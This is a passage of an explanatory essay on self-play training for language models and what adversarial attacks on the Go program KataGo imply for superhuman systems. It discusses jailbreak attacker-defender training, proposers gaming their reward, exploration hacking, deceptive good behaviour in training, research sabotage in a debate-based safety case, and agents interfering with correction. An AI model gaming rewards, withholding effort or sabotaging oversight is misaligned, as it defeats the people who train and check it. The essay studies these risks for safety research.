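The tenth model's error is therefore 10 times the first's without accumulation and 1.55 times with it. With accumulation, the error can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Later work qualifies this reply. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop additional data from improving a model. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay bounded without falling. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that screening synthetic data with even an imperfect verifier can prevent the damage.

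Absolute Zero uses Python to screen its self-generated tasks. R-Zero uses a vote, which is a much weaker screen because the votes come from the same model whose mistakes it should catch. But no screen can restore a kind of problem that the proposer has stopped setting. R-Zero penalizes the challenger for writing similar questions, and removing this penalty lowered mathematics scores by about 3 points.

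### Proofs a computer can check

Formal proof checking is the strictest verifier available. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program checks every step of a proof, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained using Lean. A network suggests the next step of a proof, and a search related to AlphaZero's explores the options. Training reinforces the steps that led to proofs Lean accepted.

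AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal statements, which a language model translated from about a million problems written by people, so its subject matter came from human mathematics. Lean can't check whether a translation is faithful. If one mistakenly contains "for every natural number n below 0", a deep theorem becomes trivial, since no such number exists, and Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof. Such errors do little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a valid exercise to prove or disprove, but they are a serious problem when someone wants the original problem solved.

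For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved completely, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed up to three days for some solutions, while contestants get nine hours in total.

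Training on variants is a good way to reach the problems that matter when someone has already identified them. KataGo's developers could do something similar only after an adversary had exposed the problem with rings. In formal mathematics, premise 4 is well supported as far as checking is concerned, but people still supplied most of the variety in AlphaProof's training.

### Breaking and repairing software

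In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue against systems such as Absolute Zero that a person who could only interact with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of the language, but not what real software projects contain. They gave their model real projects and trained it to break and repair them.

1. In the role of bug injector, the model works out how to run a project's tests. It then removes code or undoes an earlier improvement so that some tests fail.
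2. It deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug. The original versions of those tests later tell the solver what the repaired code has to do.
3. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that the tests passed before the change and fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the bug.
4. The same model, as solver, tries to repair the project. The system restores the original test files before it checks the repair, so the solver can't pass by editing the tests.
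5. A failed repair can become a new bug for another attempt.

The starting model, which had 32 billion parameters, gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a comparison model that Wei and colleagues trained on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the skill carried over to problems stated in a different way.

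Humans still supplied the projects, their history and their tests. Passing the tests shows only that a repair works in the cases they cover, so they are a weaker verifier than Lean. Training lasted only 150 steps, and the researchers estimated the noise in comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points.

The instructions for making bugs affected the results more than the reward for difficulty did. When the researchers just asked for a bug, the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and also asking it to reverse past changes worked best. Rewarding the injector according to the solver's success rate worked only negligibly better than rewarding it for any valid bug. The success rate is a single number, which seems to give the injector too little information about what made a task easy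 or hard.

Wei and colleagues also explain why a better proposer could make training worse. Suppose the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds a quarter of the time. The proposer could write a test that passes at random with a probability of 25%, and it would receive the maximum reward forever while the solver learned nothing. Banning random tests would remove the simplest form of this trick, but a proposer free to write any code could disguise it.

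A narrow proposer can do much the same with legitimate problems. It might join several similar exercises together and require the solver to get them all right. A solver that gets each exercise right half the time will get two in a row right 25% of the time. If it improves to 80%, it will get six in a row right about 26% of the time. The proposer can keep the difficulty almost ideal by changing the number of exercises, without ever setting a new kind of problem.

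Training in Go aims for perfect play by both sides, but in proposer-solver training, the proposer's best strategy may be useless to the solver. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far the proposer can drift from its original instructions and basing its tasks on large amounts of varied, real material.

### Guiding the proposer

Several later systems follow the second part of that advice. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-made examples to R-Zero's loop, so that the challenger has something to imitate. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes other methods that draw questions from documents. In one, DARC, the teacher is the same model as the student but can also read the source document, so it should produce better labels than a vote among students that can't.

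*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses the proposer more directly. A task of the right difficulty may still teach nothing useful, so the proposer gets a higher reward if training on its task would push the network's weights in a similar direction to training on a set of reference problems. For coding, the reference problems are a fixed external collection with known solutions. This should discourage the endless chain of similar exercises, but someone has to choose a collection that represents what matters, and the training can miss whatever the collection leaves out.

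Another successor, *MM-Zero* (2026), extends the loop to models that interpret images as well as text. After three rounds, one model's average in visual mathematics had risen from 50.7% to 54.1%, and average accuracy was still improving after five. R-Zero stopped improving sooner, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Five rounds are also very few compared with the millions of games in AlphaZero's training.

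### From simple games to mathematics

Another way to get a sound verifier is to keep training on games and hope that the skills transfer. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker and a simple negotiation game, and then tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model.

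| Starting model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A 10-point gain in mathematics from playing tic-tac-toe and poker is remarkable. Liu and colleagues think the games teach general habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' written reasoning, and it labelled 72% of game records late in training and 71% of mathematics solutions as using case-by-case analysis. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the mathematics solutions.

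I find it more telling that only base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, made large gains. The two models with that training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The games may mainly have brought out a habit of working carefully that other training also brings out. But they did more than deliver arbitrary rewards, since training against a fixed opponent gave smaller gains and training against one that moved at random made performance collapse.

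The verifier in these games always identifies the winner correctly, but it doesn't check the winner's reasoning. Without a correction for the advantage that one side may have in a game, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The designers also chose the games, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced a dependence on human-made problems with one on well-designed games.

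### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, self-generated tasks won't take it far beyond its human training data. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

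| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better on a single try, but it can no longer solve a problem that the original model would probably have solved in a hundred tries.

Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They tested models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly made solutions the original models could already produce more likely, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

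Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were greatest where the original model was weak. On some mathematics tasks where it was already strong, the results looked more like Yue's.

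Many failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But a single success in a huge number of attempts can be weak evidence of ability. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so with enough tries it would have played a perfect game by accident, and that wouldn't mean training only made an existing skill more reliable. Benchmarks that check only the final number make ability even harder to judge because they count lucky guesses, and a model whose guesses vary more will have more of them.

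The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Short training on familiar kinds of problem seems mainly to improve reliability, and longer training on unfamiliar kinds can probably add something new. The proposer-solver systems described here trained for hundreds of steps at most, so they are weak evidence about the effects of much longer training. A proposer that sets only problems its solver sometimes solves may also limit what the solver can learn, since the proposer gets no reward for problems the solver never solves. It can still move on to harder problems if each round of training enables the solver to solve a few more of them.

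### Attack and defence in language models

Safety training also uses self-play with an opponent. Language models refuse harmful requests, but people find wordings that get past the refusal. Developers can collect such attacks and train a model to resist them, but attackers then look for new ones. Mickel Liu and colleagues, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), trained one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker writes requests meant to produce a harmful answer, the defender responds, and another model judges the result. The model improves at both roles together, so the defender keeps facing new attacks.

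The theory is the same as for self-play in two-player zero-sum games. If training reached an equilibrium, the defender would respond safely to every request the attacker could write. This assumes that the judge always recognizes harm and that the attacker finds every weakness. A language model judges harm less reliably than the rules of Go determine a winner. The game also has to include harmless requests, or the defender could win by refusing everything.

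Liu and colleagues tested the defender on attacks the model had not produced, taken from other researchers' public benchmarks. The defender was more robust than models trained against a fixed attacker, and its attacker found more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender. These results suggest that the training taught the model to resist more than its own attacks.

But the attacks in a public benchmark don't adapt to the model being tested. A repaired version of KataGo beat the adversaries its developers already knew about, then lost to new ones trained against it. The comparable test for a language model is to freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it for a long time.

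## What the Go results imply for superhuman systems in the world

When KataGo misjudges a ring, at worst it loses a game of Go. A similar blind spot in a system that runs a company's software or advises a hospital could do real damage. How likely such blind spots are depends partly on how closely the system's work resembles Go.

### Go compared with open-ended work

| | Go | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
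| Rules | Exact, so a program can simulate every consequence of a move | Partly unknown, so any simulator leaves things out |
| Restarts | A lost training game costs a little computing time | Some mistakes are expensive or permanent |
| Outcome | The rules determine the winner | People may disagree about it, or learn it only years later |
| Moves | One of 361 points, or a pass | New tools and new abilities add options |
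| Environment | The same in every game | People, software and institutions change, partly in response to the system |

Self-play depends on exact rules and a clear outcome, so premise 4, that real tasks allow the same kind of self-generation as games, is weakest for tasks that have neither. Formal mathematics has both, and well-tested software comes fairly close.

Because Go's moves and environment are fixed, KataGo's self-play could in principle have produced every position it will ever face, yet KataGo still had blind spots. A system working in a company will also face situations that its training could not have produced, such as a program someone wrote last week. It has to rely on generalization in those situations.

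Being able to start over easily after a failure helps attackers as well as developers. KataGo's adversary could lose game after game until it found a strategy that worked. A thief who practised on a live bank would probably get caught before he found one, but a thief with a copy of the bank's system could keep practising at home.

### How an agent changes the situations it meets

A stronger Go program has the same moves available as a weaker one, but in open-ended work, greater ability can bring an agent into situations it never reached before.

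Suppose a software agent works on long tasks and has to stop at its first mistake. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the first twenty steps in 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its attempts. At 98% per step, it completes them in 67%. The improved agent therefore reaches whatever comes after the twentieth step, perhaps access to live customer records, 58 times as often on the same tasks.

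Self-generated training can partly keep up with this, because an agent that improves in practice also gets further into its practice tasks, just as two strong copies of AlphaZero reach positions that weak copies never do. But the agent can only practice on what its training environment contains. An agent that becomes good enough to find security flaws can take actions that the designers of its simulator may never have thought to include. An agent that learns to write persuasive emails can get people to do things for it, and the simulator would need simulated people who respond realistically to prepare it for that.

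Users will probably also give a more capable system harder tasks and check its work less often. A developer who tests today's version therefore learns little about the situations that next year's version will face.

### Learning after deployment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are optimistic that agents can overcome these differences. Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They concede that self-play agents never moved beyond closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They propose letting agents learn continually from the real world.

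"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that human data is running out as a source of improvement in mathematics, coding and science, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. The paper also argues that any fixed method of producing artificial data will fall behind as the learner improves, whereas an agent that acts in the world gets new data suited to its current ability. For example, a health assistant could follow a user's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice works.

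The rewards would come from measurements, such as heart rate, exam results or the strength of a new material, instead of mainly from a person's opinion of the agent's actions. A user would set a goal like "improve my fitness", a learned function would choose and combine the relevant measurements, and feedback about the user's satisfaction would correct that function over time. Silver and Sutton think a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning this way. Sutton presented the paper's main ideas again in a conference talk published by Amii, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

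This changes the coverage argument considerably, because an agent that keeps learning in use doesn't have to be trained in advance for everything it will meet in deployment. Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit, because the agent could adapt to a broken machine or a pandemic, or notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it.

An agent has to meet a new situation, perhaps many times, before it can learn from it. KataGo practised on roughly a million ring positions and then lost when the ring was slightly different. An assistant with one user might see a particular emergency only once. Developers could pool experience from many users, but the first user to face the emergency would not benefit. Silver and Sutton point out that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this may slow down AI self-improvement. It would also slow down an agent's learning about its own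 dangerous mistakes.

Measurements are also weaker verifiers than the rules of Go. A language tutor rewarded for exam results may teach little beyond the exam. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward as they go along. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would have its reward changed in response to human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. That works if people notice in time and the agent doesn't interfere. They acknowledge that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

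### Was Go an easy test?

Tseng and colleagues failed to repair the program's weaknesses, and they expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. They consider Go a favourable place to build a robust system because the program is very strong, the attacker has a limited choice of moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. Playing Go well doesn't fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit, since perfect play achieves both. In image recognition, research they cite suggests that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

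This is a good argument about systems that face a determined attacker, but it is weaker as a prediction about deployment in general, because Go is also unusually harsh in some ways. A Go program must answer every move by itself, and it can lose the game by misjudging a single group. A deployed system can stop and ask for help, and its operators can limit what it is able to do. Most of its users also want it to succeed.

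One objection to the pessimistic argument is that the attacks needed a frozen opponent and an enormous number of practice games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the ring attack, prompted an argument about whether such a win should count. Its author saw the attack as ordinary preparation, like studying Magnus Carlsen's chess games with a computer before playing him, and argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't. In reply, a commenter doubted that someone who found a way to beat Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times would really have won.

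For safety, it doesn't matter who deserves the credit. Anyone can copy a program that its developers have released, which isn't possible with a human player like Carlsen. An attacker doesn't always need the exact program, either. The ring adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, and a member of the team that built it noted in the same discussion that anyone who won that often against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world.

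The objection is stronger when a company keeps its system on its own servers, because it can then limit and monitor queries. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, but they didn't test any.

Tseng and colleagues beat all three of the programs they attacked that had some kind of defence, which weakens the objection that nobody designed the original KataGo to resist attacks. But those defences were natural first attempts, and methods that train a large population of opponents remain untested against ring attacks. The results show that robustness doesn't come easily with strength, but not that it is impossible to achieve.

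Updates are a more promising answer, provided that the system can't do too much damage before the next one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state this condition precisely. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and theirs relies on the use being "low-stakes", a term they take from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. If a single decision can cost at most ρ, and the system makes k decisions before it is retrained, then

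$$\rho k \ll \text{total value at stake}.$$

An AI system that approves refunds of up to £100 and retrains after every 1,000 decisions can lose at most £100,000 between updates, which a large retailer could survive. If one decision could black out a region, even retraining after every decision would be too late. Retraining also prevents further losses only if it fixes the problem, and KataGo's updates mainly fixed the kinds of ring they included.

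Finally, people may be able to tolerate rare failures. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates in the discussion of the explainer that large rings in real danger arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

But the rarity of a situation offers no protection once somebody can bring it about deliberately. Copies of an AI system also share their blind spots, so a story that fools one copy of an AI clerk will probably fool the others, whereas a fraudster who fools one human clerk may have to invent a new story for the next.

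### A wrong judgement or a wrong aim

The ring attack reveals a failure of competence. KataGo's search chooses moves largely by their estimated chance of winning, and this estimate typically stays high until well after the ring can no longer be saved. The program's moves are directed at winning, but its estimate of the position is wrong. If they were directed at something else, such as building large groups for their own sake, it would probably keep building them even when it estimated that doing so would lose the game.

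Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the other kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

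They call this goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Their formal definition requires that the agent earns little reward in the new situation and that, on average over its behaviour τ there,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the probability of the behaviour if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The right side is its probability if the system is following a fixed pattern of behaviour without a goal, averaged over the possible patterns. An agent that got stuck against the first wall would earn little reward too, but it wouldn't look like it was pursuing anything.

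The researchers found similar results in other games.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is always in a maze's upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Find a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests, with keys in short supply | Keys plentiful, chests scarce | Often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

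In the yellow gem example, whether the aim was wrong depends on what the designers had in mind, because nothing in training determined whether the colour or the shape mattered.

More training of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem in CoinRun. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same behaviour on every training level, so success on 100,000 such levels is no evidence for one over the other. A few levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour are far more informative. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin would collect a randomly placed one on 90% of levels, while an agent that just runs right would reach it on 30%. If an agent collects three coins in ten levels, this result is about 30,000 times as likely from the second agent as from the first.

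Such levels also work well for training. When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning on the new levels without reward information also pursued the coin. These results are encouraging, but the designers already knew which two goals they had to tell apart.

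Good behaviour on self-generated data can rule out some aims. If a Go program preferred large groups to winning, it would lose games in self-play and training would correct it. But such data can't distinguish between aims that call for the same actions throughout training. Safety researchers worry that a system might behave well in training because it expects this to serve some other goal later. Its record could be identical to that of a system with the intended aim.

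Self-generated data has a further limitation here because the learner influences which situations arise. In CoinRun, people revealed the agent's aim by moving the coin. A system that sets its own tasks might never produce one that reveals its aim, whether by accident or on purpose. Evidence about motives therefore has to come from tests that somebody else designs or from looking inside the network. Looking inside can also mislead, because different parts of a network can learn different aims. The part of the CoinRun agent that estimated future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chose its actions.

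Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong aim may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent causes harm only by accident. That seems right when no one is trying to exploit the agent. The Go attacks suggest an exception, because an opponent who understands where a system is incompetent can steer it toward an outcome the opponent wants.

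### Debate as a use of self-play

Some researchers hope to use self-play to make superhuman systems safer. People can't reliably reward good answers if they can't tell which answers are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two copies of a system to argue in front of a human judge.

1. Both debaters see a question and give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which may point out flaws in what the other has said.
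3. The judge decides who said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gets the reward, so the game is zero-sum.

"AI Safety via Debate" explains the idea with Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and they can continue until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. The game follows only one path through an immense tree of possibilities, but if both players are strong, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

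The same trick can settle questions too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In general, Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

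*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) claims that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the hope is that at every Nash equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play will find something close to an equilibrium. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives this idea some mathematical support. For problems with a suitable debate protocol, the debater arguing for the correct answer has a strategy with the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time, though training still has to find that strategy.

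Two copies of KataGo could both consider a ring of stones safe when perfect play would capture it. The ring's owner would then win, and the novice would count the score correctly, but the verdict would be wrong because neither copy found the capture. A player at equilibrium would have found it, but self-play made KataGo superhuman while leaving it very far from equilibrium.

Irving and colleagues tested debate in a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the debaters chose pixels by searching, with full access to the judge, and had no trained network of their own, so the experiment didn't include the generalization errors that made KataGo lose.

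The judge may also have blind spots. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The debaters could then practise against this model, much as the Go adversary practised against KataGo, and learn arguments that fool it. The opposing debater can object, but this only helps if the model judges the objection correctly. New human verdicts could correct the model, but collecting them would take more human time. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't meant to solve robustness problems and that developers will also need other methods.

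Evidence from language models is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a positive result. According to Buhl and colleagues, however, debate has helped when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, but it hasn't had the same success when they know little or nothing more than the judge. The second case is important because superhuman systems would often have an advantage in reasoning as well as information.

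### Exploration and errors in the 2025 safety case

Buhl, Irving and colleagues apply debate to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset everything. The main danger is that the agent might sabotage research, for example by faking results. Their argument holds only if training comes close to an equilibrium of the debate game, the agent is rarely wrong at that equilibrium, its error rate stays low in use, and the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

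The first claim depends on exploration. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. KataGo missed its own weakness unintentionally, but the result is similar because training can't reward a move that the system never tries. Buhl and colleagues ask for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't missing out on much reward, which would avoid having to define or detect bad motives. They call the lack of such guarantees a major gap.

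One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Researchers attacked KataGo in almost exactly this way, and their experience suggests caution, because the original ring adversary began to win only after a long stall. A test that stopped early would have missed KataGo's weakness.

Another problem is that an argument may have a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope that a new form of debate, in which one side makes claims and the other assigns probabilities to them, will make such arguments a losing strategy. This form of debate would work only for questions whose answers don't change when those probabilities shift slightly.

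To keep errors rare after deployment, the developers would continue to run debates about the agent's actions and retrain it on the results. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, then ask whether the agent could make enough of them in one run to sabotage the research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of one per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors occur independently, the chance of sabotage is about one in nine million per run. But continued training may also make the agent more capable, and Buhl and colleagues recognize that it might then need fewer bad actions for sabotage. If three were enough, the chance would rise to 8%, even if the error rate stayed the same.

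The assumption that errors are independent matters as much as the numbers. A blind spot can produce many errors at once, and an agent with a bad goal might save its errors for a single run. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building up sabotage over several runs, but it doesn't stop errors from clustering within one. Repeated checks have the same weakness. The developers would hold several debates on the finished paper and accept it only if it passed every time. If five debates each miss a flaw 10% of the time and are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the debaters share a blind spot, the later debates may catch almost nothing that the first one missed.

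Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong version of this argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life. This criticism applies especially to an agent that keeps learning, because an argument that holds at release may fail after a month of further training.

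The sketch also applies only where a few mistakes cannot cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues doubt this will be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those, they suggest holding debates about many possible actions before the agent takes any of them. Debate could then catch a mistake before it did harm, provided one of the debaters could recognize it.
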